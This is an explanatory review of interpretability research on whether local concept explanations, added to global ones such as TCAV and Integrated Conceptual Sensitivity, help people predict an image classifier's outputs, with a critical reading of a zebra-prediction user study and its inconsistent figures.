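# Do per-image explanations, added to global concept explanations, help people predict an image classifier?

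## What does it mean to predict a model, and what do global and local explanations tell a person?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. The network passes the picture's pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before, and produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's top-1 prediction. The network learns how to turn pixels into scores by training on labelled examples, not from rules that a person wrote. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 classes, and its top-1 prediction was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images. Later networks do much better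 but still make mistakes, and a person cannot tell why a photo got a particular label by looking at the network's millions of internal numbers.

Explanation methods try to fill that gap. A global explanation describes what the classifier relies on for a whole class ("stripes matter for zebra"). A local explanation describes what it relied on for one particular image ("here the stripes mattered little and the horse-like shape a lot"). A developer could easily offer users both, but it is less obvious whether people who have the global explanation predict the classifier's outputs better when they also get the local one.

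### Guessing the model's answer

Predicting a classifier means saying which label it will give an image, even if that label is wrong. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, show a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50, a widely used network design, labels "shovel". The correct prediction is therefore "shovel", although a person labelling the photograph would probably answer "astronaut". Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, separated the two tasks by asking participants two questions about each image: would you label this image "zebra", and do you expect the model to predict "zebra"?

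Researchers call success at the forecasting task simulatability. In the definition of Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a model is simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, write it as an accuracy. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output on input *x* and Ψ(*x*) is the person's guess, then

simulatability = average over the test inputs of 1{Ψ(*x*) = *f*(*x*)},

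where 1{…} equals 1 when the guess matches the output and 0 when it does not. In other words, it is the share of inputs on which the person's guess equals the model's output. The true label appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a classifier sorts ten photographs into "zebra" and "not zebra" and gets eight right. Its two mistakes are a distant zebra in mist, which it calls "not zebra", and a striped sofa, which it calls "zebra". A person who knows nothing about the classifier and always gives the true label will match it on eight of the ten photographs. Their simulatability score is 0.8, even though they fail to predict either of its mistakes. In general, someone who always gives the true label gets a score equal to the model's accuracy.

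For this reason, experimenters often deliberately include items that the model gets wrong. Hase and Bansal balanced their data so that the model was right on half the items and wrong on half. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did the same in two of its three tasks, the ones where participants would recognise the animals. A participant who always names the true object then scores 0.5, which is chance level when there are two classes.

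Even with balancing, a person may predict a model's errors by making the same ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which language models stood in for people and predicted text classifiers. The language models saw a description of the task and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, and still scored above 0.7 on several balanced datasets. A perfect score on the half the classifier got right would give only 0.5, so to reach 0.7 they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors. Accuracy therefore means little without a comparison group that saw no explanations. Colin and colleagues include this comparison in their utility score, which is prediction accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them. In their task with huskies and wolves,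 accuracy over three tests averaged about 82% for people trained with one kind of heatmap and about 62% for people trained without any, giving a utility score of 1.34.

Knowing the true answer can differ from knowing the model's answer, as a small pilot in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) shows. Thirty-three participants saw a photo of a bird with four explanations, each giving the evidence for a different species, and chose one. With the paper's own classifier, people chose the true species on 43.4% of trials and the species the model had predicted on 51.5%. Because the instructions asked for the true species, the 51.5% reflects which explanation people found convincing and only indirectly how well they could predict the model.

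### Why predict a model at all

Colin and colleagues treat predicting a model's output as a test of understanding, because people who have grasped the rules a model follows should be able to apply them to a new case. Users of a working system don't usually need to make this prediction, since they can read the output.

Predicting a model also helps people decide when to rely on it. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe an ideal user who can decide for every possible input whether to trust the system. Real users have only a rough idea of this, learnt from limited experience with the system. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) uses the term "error boundary" for where a model starts to go wrong. People who know this boundary know when to override the model. Without that knowledge, they may accept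 wrong advice or reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these failures, calls the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance.

To foresee a model's errors, a person must be able to predict its output (simulatability) and also know the right answer. Most people can recognise a zebra. But in another of Colin and colleagues' tasks, lay participants had to predict how a network would sort leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. Someone who learns to predict that network has learnt its strategy, and possibly something about the plants, but still cannot tell when the network is wrong.

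Asking people whether they feel able to predict a system is easier than testing whether they can, but it is a poor substitute. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure that feeling and used it in a study of 200 people working with a text sentiment classifier. Adding explanations changed how predictable the system seemed to participants but did not change how correct their predictions were. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that the explanations people rated highly were the ones that helped them predict how a model would respond to an edited input.

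### Pixels and concepts

Explanations also differ in their vocabulary, and the older vocabulary is pixels. An attribution map is a heatmap over one image showing which pixels most influenced the output. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues calculate how fast a class's score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and their map shows pixels with a large rate of change as bright. This takes one backward pass through the network, and the result applies only to that image. Many later attribution methods refine this approach, while others cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

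The same paper contains a global counterpart. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image rather than a photograph and adjust its pixels step by step to make the score for a chosen class as high as possible, with a penalty that keeps the pixel values from growing too large. The result is a synthetic picture of the class as the network encodes it, often mixing several aspects of the object's appearance.

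Averaging the heatmaps of many zebra photos does not give a global explanation, as Schrouff and colleagues point out, because a pixel's importance is tied to its image. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may lie on a stripe in one photo and on the sky in the next. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures in which the heatmap highlights the ears more in one than in the other. To find out how much ears matter for "cat", a person would have to go through the maps one by one and form an impression.

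Another limitation of heatmaps, according to Colin and colleagues, is that they show "where" the evidence is but not "what" it is. A bright patch on a dog's ear doesn't show whether the network responded to the ear's pointed tip, its width or its fur.

Concepts are meant to help with both difficulties. A concept is a feature people can name or recognise, such as "striped", used as the unit of explanation in place of pixels. Since a network has no component labelled "striped", researchers must first find out where the concept sits inside it. Kim and colleagues do so with a concept activation vector, or CAV:

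1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. For some concepts Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images.
2. Feed them all to the network and record, at one chosen layer, the list of numbers (the activations) that each picture produces. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the striped points from the random ones as well as possible.
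4. Take the arrow that stands at right angles to the boundary and points to the striped side. This arrow is the CAV.

A CAV is a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for a concept. Moving along the "striped" CAV makes the activations more like those of striped things. To get a global measure of how much stripes matter for zebras, Kim and colleagues compute the fraction of zebra photos in a set for which a tiny step in that direction would raise the zebra score. Because even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a CAV, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent.

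This method requires someone to choose a concept, such as "striped", in advance. Fel and colleagues avoid that step by cutting the training images into crops and using matrix factorisation to find a small set of recurring directions in the crops' activations. People can then interpret each direction by looking at the crops that express it most strongly. For the class "chain saw", the directions seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, a tree trunk and, less expectedly, jeans. Ranking these directions by influence gives a global explanation. For a single image, the method produces concept attribution maps, which are heatmaps showing where the network detected each concept. On the astronaut photo, an ordinary heatmap only marks a region, while the concept maps mark "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear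 snow. This makes the strange label easier to understand. Schrouff and colleagues' local explanations instead give a numerical score for how much each concept contributed to the output on one image.

| | In pixels | In concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Global (a whole class) | A synthetic picture that drives the score of one class as high as possible (Simonyan and colleagues) | "A step towards 'striped' raises the zebra score on most zebra photos" (Kim and colleagues) |
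| Local (one image) | A heatmap of the pixels that most affect the class score on this photo (Simonyan and colleagues) | "'Dirt' here and 'ski pants' there led to the label 'shovel'" (Fel and colleagues) |

A global concept explanation leaves a person with more work than a local one. As *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes, when people predict one fixed model on a series of inputs, the global explanation is the same for every item. It therefore cannot distinguish one test image from another. People have to look at the photo, judge whether the concept is present and how strongly, and guess whether that is enough for the label. A local concept explanation spares them much of this work.

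### Whether explanations stay on screen during the test

Most simulatability studies have a learning phase, in which people see inputs with the model's outputs, and a test phase, in which they predict the outputs for new inputs. Researchers can show explanations only in the learning phase or in both phases.

In the test that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, a person gets an input along with its explanation and predicts the model's output. This allows leakage, where the explanation gives away the output that the person is supposed to predict. Hase and Bansal mention LIME, a method that approximates a model around a single input and reports a predicted probability as part of the explanation. A person can predict the output from that number with little thought. Colin and colleagues imagine a heatmap that encodes only the classifier's decision, which would let people predict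 perfectly without understanding the classifier. Global explanations don't carry this risk for individual images, since one fixed statement cannot encode a different answer for each image.

Both teams therefore withheld explanations at test. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this cycle three times. Under this stricter arrangement, a local explanation can help only if it teaches people something general that carries over from the images they studied to new ones. Participants' memory also starts to matter. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples during the test, but Hase and Bansal did not.

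Three experiments compare global explanations alone with global and local explanations together, but they differ in whether participants see explanations during the test. Schrouff and colleagues had machine-learning researchers and practitioners predict a network's zebra decisions with the per-image concept scores visible during the test, and found a large gain from adding them. Fel and colleagues followed Colin and colleagues' procedure, which shows explanations only in the learning phase, and found a clear gain in one of three tasks. Poché and colleagues, in *ConSim*, also withheld explanations during the test. They used language models instead of people and text classifiers instead of image classifiers, and found no gain.

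## How can one method score a concept both for a class and for a single image?

In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment, the global explanation and the per-image concept scores come from the same measure, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). The score for a single image is the local explanation, and the scores of many zebra photos together make up the global one. ICS combines the older methods TCAV, which uses concepts but describes only whole classes, and integrated gradients, which explains single images but usually in terms of pixels.

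### TCAV: on how many images does the concept help?

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the global measure that Kim and colleagues built on their CAVs. Take one zebra photo and one layer of the network. Let *a* be the photo's activations at that layer, *h*(*a*) the zebra output that the rest of the network computes from them, and *v* the "striped" CAV, scaled to length 1. The network's sensitivity to stripes on this photo is

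S = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the zebra output changes as each activation changes. Multiplying it by the CAV entry by entry and adding the products gives the rate of change in the direction of the concept. In a toy layer with two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the output by about 0.04.

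The TCAV score is the share of the class's images on which S is positive. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence, so Kim and colleagues test whether the scores from repeated CAV training differ from 0.5. The score uses only the sign of S, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 10, though they note that a different score could take the size into account.

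To test whether this matters, Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network whose reasoning they could check. Its training data, BARS, is a synthetic set of noisy black images with bars that are red or green and vertical or horizontal. The network learnt to tell the orientation and classified every test image correctly. Colour was irrelevant to its predictions, since changing only a bar's colour moved the output probability by just 0.0011 on average. But a linear classifier could predict the colour perfectly from the activations at every layer, so colour had a good CAV. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers, with a positive influence in the first two and a negative one in the last. The colour sensitivities were smaller than the orientation sensitivities, but TCAV counts only signs, so its scores don't reflect that difference.

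When Schrouff and colleagues retrained the CAVs on resampled pictures, the TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1 instead of settling near 0.5. This is unavoidable at the last layer of a two-class model. The output there depends on a single weighted sum of the activations, so a step along the CAV moves every image's output in the same direction, and the score can only be 0 or 1 (unless the CAV has no effect, in which case the score isn't meaningful). For an irrelevant concept, chance differences between the training pictures determine whether the score is 0 or 1.

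*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that a CAV becomes steadier as the number of examples grows, but that the sign of a sensitivity near zero can remain random. It replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

Sensitivity can also be low for a concept that the network relies on. It is computed from a gradient, which describes the response to a tiny change in the image, and a network whose output is already near its maximum may hardly respond. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem, called saturation, with a function of *x* that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1. In the same way, a network that gives "zebra" a probability near 1 because of the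 stripes could show almost no sensitivity to stripes. A high sensitivity is also hard to interpret. As Schrouff and colleagues point out, moving towards the concept might raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

### Integrated gradients: measuring along the whole way

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path. The path starts at a reference input, which stands for "no information" and is often a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual image. For pixel *i*,

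attribution of pixel *i* = (its value in the image − its value in the reference) × (average gradient for that pixel along the path).

In the one-variable example, let the reference be 0 and the input 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

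The attributions of all pixels add up to the output on the image minus the output on the reference, a property called completeness. If a classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.95 on a photo and 0.01 on a black reference image, the pixel attributions sum to 0.94.

How the scores divide the change in output among the features still depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two features, where one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. With the straight path, the feature that ends at 1 gets all the credit for the rise. Another method switches the features on one after the other and averages over both orders, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these methods somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms lead to the straight-line formula, but according to *Local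 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each set fixes the kind of path in advance.

### The ICS formula

Schrouff and colleagues apply the same idea to a concept. They move from pixels to the activations at one layer and follow only the part of the change that lies along the CAV. With *a*′ for the activations of the reference input,

ICS = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × [average of ∇*h* · *v* along the straight path from *a*′ to *a*].

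The left bracket measures how much further the image lies in the direction of the concept than the reference does. The right bracket is TCAV's sensitivity, averaged over the path instead of taken at its end.

The ICS multiplies how much more of a concept the image has than the reference by how strongly the concept counts towards the class. For stripes, the score is zero if the image is as striped as the reference, or if stripes don't affect the classifier's output for the class. It is positive if the image is more striped than the reference and stripes count towards the class. It is also positive if the image is less striped and stripes count against the class, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A positive ICS therefore doesn't always mean that the concept is in the image.

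On BARS, the scores matched what the network was known to do. Colour scored close to zero on individual images, while orientation scored about +0.5 on vertical bars and −0.5 on horizontal ones. For real photographs, there is no known behaviour to check the scores against. Schrouff and colleagues show three hand-picked zebra pictures, ranging from far away to close up. As the zebra fills more of the frame, the score for "striped" rises and the score for "horse" falls, which is at least what one would expect.

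### From one image to a class, and what counts as zero

The global score is the average ICS over many images of the class. Both explanations use the same scale, so a person can compare them and see, for instance, that stripes mattered more on this photo than on most zebra photos.

Averaging per-image scores also keeps their sizes, which TCAV discards. Schrouff and colleagues compared the methods by taking a concept's global score in a network that needs the concept and subtracting its score in a network that ignores it. For TCAV, the ideal difference is 0.5 (1 minus 0.5). On BARS, the 95% interval for TCAV ran from 0 to 1 in five of six combinations of concept and layer, and contained only 0 in the sixth. For ICS with a black reference image, the typical difference was between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval came near 0.

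Whether an ICS of, say, 0.02 is large depends on what a meaningless direction would score. Schrouff and colleagues find out by shuffling:

1. They resample the concept pictures and the comparison pictures 100 times and train a CAV on each sample.
2. For each sample they also shuffle the labels ten times, so that "striped" is attached to pictures at random, and train a CAV on each shuffled version.
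3. They keep a concept only if its real CAVs separate new pictures better than nearly all the shuffled ones do.
4. They compute ICS with the shuffled CAVs as well. The spread of these scores is the null distribution, and a real score that falls inside it is no better than chance.

The comparison works for a class and for a single image. In the zebra example, TCAV scored "dotted" at 0.176 and "zigzagged" at 0.0002, which would mean both count against "zebra", but the ICS scores for both overlapped with the null distribution. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop the same score of 1, whereas ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV also gave high scores to the players' perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91), but the ICS scores for both were indistinguishable from chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network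 is unbiased.

### Two cases without an integral

For two choices of reference, ICS reduces to a short formula, and these formulas show more clearly what the score measures.

In a model that decides between two classes, the last layer multiplies the activations by a list of class weights *w*, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability *p*. The reference is the closest point at which the model is undecided (*p* = 0.5).

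The shortest way from that point to the image runs parallel to *w*. The displacement along the CAV is therefore the length of this path times the cosine of the angle between *v* and *w*, a number between −1 and 1 that says how closely the two directions agree. The sensitivity to the concept at any point is the slope of the probability along the path, times the same cosine. Multiplying the two brackets brings in the cosine twice. What remains, length times average slope, is simply the rise in probability from 0.5 to *p*. So

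ICS = cosine² × (*p* − 0.5).

With a cosine of 0.3, an image with a predicted zebra probability of 0.95 scores 0.09 × 0.45 = 0.0405. An image with a probability of 0.10 scores 0.09 × (−0.40) = −0.036. The table adds two more invented concepts.

| Concept (cosine with the class weights) | Image with *p* = 0.95 | Image with *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped (0.3) | 0.0405 | −0.036 |
| Savannah (0.1) | 0.0045 | −0.004 |
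| Dotted (−0.3) | 0.0405 | −0.036 |

A square is never negative, so on any one image all the concepts have the same sign (or are zero). The sign depends only on whether *p* is above or below 0.5, so a study that showed people these scores while they predict the model's answer would reveal that answer. "Dotted" gets the same score as "striped" even though it points away from "zebra", because the image has fewer dots than the undecided reference and that absence supports "zebra". The proportions between the concepts are also fixed, so "striped" scores nine times as much as "savannah" on every image. In this form, the local score adds only the model's own probability to a fixed list of concept weights.

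The other short formula works for models with many classes. Here the reference is the image's own activations with some of the concept taken out: *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*, where λ sets how much to remove. The path now runs exactly along the CAV and nothing changes in any other direction. By completeness, the concept gets all of the change:

ICS = output with the concept − output without it.

If removing the stripes lowers the zebra output from 0.95 to 0.60, "striped" scores 0.35. If removing "dotted" raises the output from 0.95 to 0.97, "dotted" scores −0.02. Scores for different concepts can therefore have different signs on the same image, which the formula for the undecided reference does not allow.

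"Without the concept" refers to altered activations, though, not to a photograph of a zebra without stripes. Schrouff and colleagues warn that these activations may not match those of any real image. They also found that a visually identical image could produce activations on the opposite side of the concept boundary while the model's prediction stayed the same. The difference in output is therefore not the causal effect of the stripes in the picture.

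### How far to trust the numbers

The choice of reference changes the scores a great deal. Even a blank image may not be neutral. The BARS network classified a white image as a vertical bar with full confidence, and it gave a black one a 62% probability of being vertical. In a harder test, Schrouff and colleagues used BAM, a dataset of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, and compared networks trained to name the object with networks trained to name the scene. At the last layer of a ResNet50, the difference in score between relevant and irrelevant concepts was 0.73 to 0.92 with a concept-removing reference, 0.15 to 0.21 with a black image, and 0.03 to 0.06 with an undecided reference. The concept-removing reference also depends on an arbitrary setting, λ. A small λ makes every score small, and a large one can make every direction look important.

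Any error in the CAV also affects ICS. When a layer has thousands of dimensions and a concept has only about a hundred pictures, many different directions separate those pictures equally well. In the formula with the squared cosine, a poorly estimated CAV can greatly shrink the score. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/2,048, so its score is close to zero. On BARS, when Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of training pictures from 30 per dimension to 0.1, the difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45% to 15%. On BAM, ICS did worst in the wide early layers. In the earliest ResNet50 layer they report, the interval for five of six concepts included zero even with the concept-removing reference. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept pictures helped in most layers.

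*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that CAVs computed with a widely used kind of linear classifier can produce arbitrary TCAV scores, because the direction that best separates two sets of pictures is also affected by noise. CAVs built from the concept's own pattern in the activations measured sensitivity correctly in a controlled test.

Finally, ICS scores don't add up to the output. Integrated gradients is complete because the pixels don't overlap and together make up the whole image. The concepts on a researcher's list can overlap, as "horse" and "four-legged" do, and no list covers everything the network responds to. In the formula with the undecided reference, two nearly identical concepts with cosines of 0.8 would together receive 1.28 times the rise in probability they are supposed to explain. Six unrelated concepts with cosines of 0.3 would together receive 0.54 times the rise,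 leaving almost half of it unexplained. Low scores may therefore mean that the evidence lies in a concept nobody tested.

### Later methods with the same aim

ICS gives a number but doesn't show where in the image the concept is. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) provides both a score and a location. The method subtracts the average activations of random pictures from those of concept pictures to get the CAV, then uses the CAV to draw a concept attribution map. It next applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations, with all zeros as the baseline, and adds up the attributions that belong to the concept and fall in the mapped region. Averaging over about 200 images gives the global score. In one of the paper's examples, a network labels an ox "dalmatian", and "spotted" accounts for more than half of the class score.

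To check the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. A letter tag marked the class on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures, depending on the network. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong tags, where a large drop in accuracy meant that a network relied on the tags. The Visual-TCAV scores broadly followed these drops. For networks trained with tags, however, TCAV gave high scores to both the tags and the objects, regardless of which mattered more.

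However, Visual-TCAV keeps only positive evidence. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures classified any image without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no credit, but because it scores only what is present in an image, it could not show that the prediction depended on the missing tags. Like ICS, it also lacks completeness over the chosen concepts.

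Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to do without hand-picked concepts in *ConEx*. They use language and image models to propose features such as "floppy ears" and find them in the pictures. They weight each concept by the relative fall in the class probability when they blank out its region, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. This resembles ICS with a concept-removing reference, but they remove the concept from a region of the image instead of along a direction in the activations. Averaging the concept maps over a class gives a global score.

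Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, instead start from directions found by matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT, and explain why the network preferred one class to another. They apply integrated gradients to the amount of each concept in the image, with the absence of all concepts as the reference. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, one of the concepts extracted from beagle pictures favoured "foxhound". Because the concepts together rebuild the activations, completeness holds again, but only for the rebuilt activations, which lose some of the original information. Visser and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact size of a score.

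*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that integrated gradients is only one of several pixel methods that can also score concepts. Others include leaving out one concept at a time and the variance-based measure used in CRAFT. The way local scores are turned into a global score can also differ. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by its gradient to get the local score. Their global score is the largest local score among the inputs that the model assigns to a class, so a concept that matters a lot for one input can rank high even if it hardly matters for the rest.

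## What happened when people were given global explanations, both kinds, or none?

In a study that Schrouff and colleagues added to their paper in January 2022, participants who saw both kinds of explanation predicted the network's answer on 82% of the images, compared with 65% for those who saw only the global explanation and 69% for those who saw no explanation. The first version of the paper, from June 2021, had no experiment with people. Its ICS scores for zebra photos looked sensible, but Schrouff and colleagues warned that such impressions are prone to confirmation bias and that only a study with people could show whether the local scores are useful.

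### The zebra task

Of the 110 machine-learning researchers and practitioners who expressed interest, 78 finished the study. Their experience with machine learning ranged from classes only to 25 years in the field. About two thirds of each group joined a one-hour live session, which began with 10 to 15 minutes of instructions and ended with a group discussion. The rest watched a recording of the instructions and filled in the form in their own time.

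The network chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the study concerned only "zebra". For each image, participants first gave their own label and then predicted the network's. Beforehand, they learnt that the network was right on 77.9% of ImageNet images overall and on 92% of a sample of zebra photos. They also looked at typical zebra photos from ImageNet and, as their only practice, at three zebra photos with the network's answers, two correct and one wrong.

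The test used 40 images that Schrouff and colleagues picked by hand from the web. Many were edge cases, such as one that could pass for either a bird or a zebra. On ordinary zebra photos, by contrast, someone who always guessed "zebra" would correctly predict the classifier's answer 92% of the time.

Of the three groups, the first (27 people) saw only the images, and the second (28 people) also saw a global explanation based on six concepts. Schrouff and colleagues built each concept by contrasting two sets of about 100 pictures, and told participants in words how much each concept mattered.

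| Concept | Contrast between the two sets of pictures | Influence on "zebra", as described to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animals against objects, plants, buildings and bridges | One of the two main influences |
| Striped | Striped against dotted textures | One of the two main influences |
| Savannah | Grassy backgrounds against other scenes | Some influence |
| Four-legged | Four-legged animals against random animals | A little influence |
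| Horse shape | Horses and donkeys against random animals | Important for some images, but not overall |
| Colour | Black and white against more colourful patterns | Hardly any influence, though colourful images seemed slightly less likely to be "zebra" |

A plot showed the same information as numbers. For each concept, it used colour for the spread of ICS scores over many zebra photos and grey for the spread for random concepts. The plot stayed on screen with every question, along with the advice that an image with clearly visible stripes was more likely to get the label "zebra".

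The third group, with 23 people, had all of this and a second plot for each test image, where a coloured line marked the concept's score on that image. If the line fell inside the grey area, the network had not detected the concept or had not relied on it. A clearly positive score meant that "zebra" was more likely, and a clearly negative one meant that it was less likely. Most scores were below 0.1, so participants had to compare them with the grey area to judge whether they were large. Since this plot was visible during the test, leakage could explain the results.

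The scores were not always enough to determine the top-1 prediction, though, because they describe the evidence for "zebra" and the prediction also depends on the other 999 classes. Schrouff and colleagues told the third group that an image with evidence for "zebra" might still fit another class better.

### The overall result

| | No explanation | Global only | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
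| Participants | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy in predicting the network | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| The same, in images out of 40 | 27.6 | 26 | 32.8 |
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Adding the local scores to the global explanation raised the average by 17 percentage points, or almost seven images out of 40. This difference is very unlikely to be due to who happened to be in each group. Even if individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of 12 points, or nearly five images, the difference between the groups would be about five times its standard error.

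The choice of images is a bigger source of uncertainty. A gain of seven images could come from a small improvement on most of the 40, or from about seven images going from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. In the second case, the result would depend heavily on which pictures Schrouff and colleagues had found on the web. A new set of edge cases might produce a much larger or smaller gain, and adding more participants would not reduce this uncertainty.

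The last row of the table shows how much participants in the same group agreed with each other. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If half of all answers were "zebra", two people answering at random would agree half the time. The kappa of 0.60 in the group with both kinds of explanation would then mean that two people gave the same answer on 80% of the images. The kappas of 0.35 without explanations and 0.28 with only the global one would mean about 68% and 64%. Values of 0.28 and 0.35 are usually labelled "fair", and 0.60 "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement between doctors, describes these labels as arbitrary but well recognised.

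People who are usually right usually agree, so the higher accuracy explains some of the higher agreement, but not all of it. If two people are each right on 82% of the images and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 70% of them (0.82² + 0.18²). Participants in the third group agreed on 80%, so they must have tended to make their mistakes on the same images. This would make sense if they were all following the same scores, including where the scores were misleading. The other two groups also agreed more than their accuracy implies, presumably because some photos mislead everyone.

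### Where the improvement came from

Schrouff and colleagues divided the images into 19 that the network got right, 11 that it got wrong and 10 that people found hard to label.

Participants without explanations had an accuracy of 0.66 on the images the network got right and 0.68 on its errors, so they were not simply giving the true label. They foresaw seven or eight of the 11 errors, but also expected errors on six or seven of the 19 images the network got right. They had evidently understood that the test contained difficult pictures and could guess which ones looked difficult, but they were poor at telling which of those the network would get wrong.

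Some of the network's errors that people predicted may just be mistakes that people make too. People themselves consistently mislabelled a few of the images, including one of a zebra with polka dots.

With both kinds of explanation, accuracy on the network's errors was 0.74, or about eight errors out of 11 instead of seven and a half. The difference was not statistically significant. If every answer is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −2 to +14 percentage points, which includes both no gain and a gain as large as the one over all images. So the study does not show that local scores reveal a model's errors, but 11 images are too few to rule it out.

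Most of the improvement was on the other 29 images, which the network classified correctly. The averages for the third group imply an accuracy of about 0.80 on these images, compared with 0.66 for people without explanations. That is about four more correct predictions per person, compared with less than one more on the images the network got wrong. The third group therefore less often expected mistakes that didn't happen. That can reduce under-reliance, but it doesn't help people recognize when the model is about to fail.

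### Did the global explanation make people worse?

People with only the global explanation scored four percentage points lower than people with no explanation, a difference of 1.6 images out of 40. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that the global explanation slightly hurt their predictions. The p-value is 0.03, so a difference at least this large would turn up in about 3% of studies if the explanation had no effect.

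That figure is not corrected for the three comparisons among the three groups, which make it more likely that one looks significant by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. This lowers the threshold to about 0.017, so 0.03 is no longer significant. Schrouff and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of correction when testing several concepts at once. Holm's method, which is less strict, tests the smallest p-value first and relaxes the threshold for each following one. Under this method, 0.03 would be significant as long as the other two comparisons are clearly significant, which seems likely given their size.

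The evidence that the global explanation lowered accuracy is therefore borderline. There is much stronger evidence that it did not help by a useful amount. If its true effect were a gain of, say, five points, a result four points below the group without explanations would be very surprising.

### Numbers that do not fit together

Several figures in the paper are inconsistent, most importantly those for accuracy. The overall average should equal the average over the three sets of images, weighted by their sizes (19, 11 and 10). For the third group, this calculation gives about 0.78, but the reported figure is 0.82. For the group without explanations, the averages for the three sets are 0.66, 0.68 and 0.65, but the reported overall average is 0.69. No weighting can produce 0.69, because an average cannot be higher than all of its parts. Schrouff and colleagues may have used a median in one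 place and a mean in the other, or left out some images, but this is a guess.

The discrepancy barely changes the main result. Recalculating from the parts gives 0.66 for the group without explanations and 0.78 for the group with both kinds, a difference of 12 points, compared with 13 in the reported totals. If 0.78 is the true score for the group with both kinds and the 0.65 for the global-only group is correct, adding local scores improved the result by 13 points (about five images) instead of 17 points.

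The comparison of the groups' backgrounds also has a problem. Participants rated their knowledge of interpretability methods from 0 (none) to 3 (they had done research in the field). The averages were 1.8 without explanations, 1.5 with the global explanation and 1.1 with both kinds. Schrouff and colleagues report no significant differences, but given their standard deviations, the gap between 1.8 and 1.1 is about 3.5 times its standard error, which would be significant in an ordinary t-test. They say they compared experience using "paired" t-tests, which would not suit groups of different people, though they may have meant that they compared the groups in pairs.

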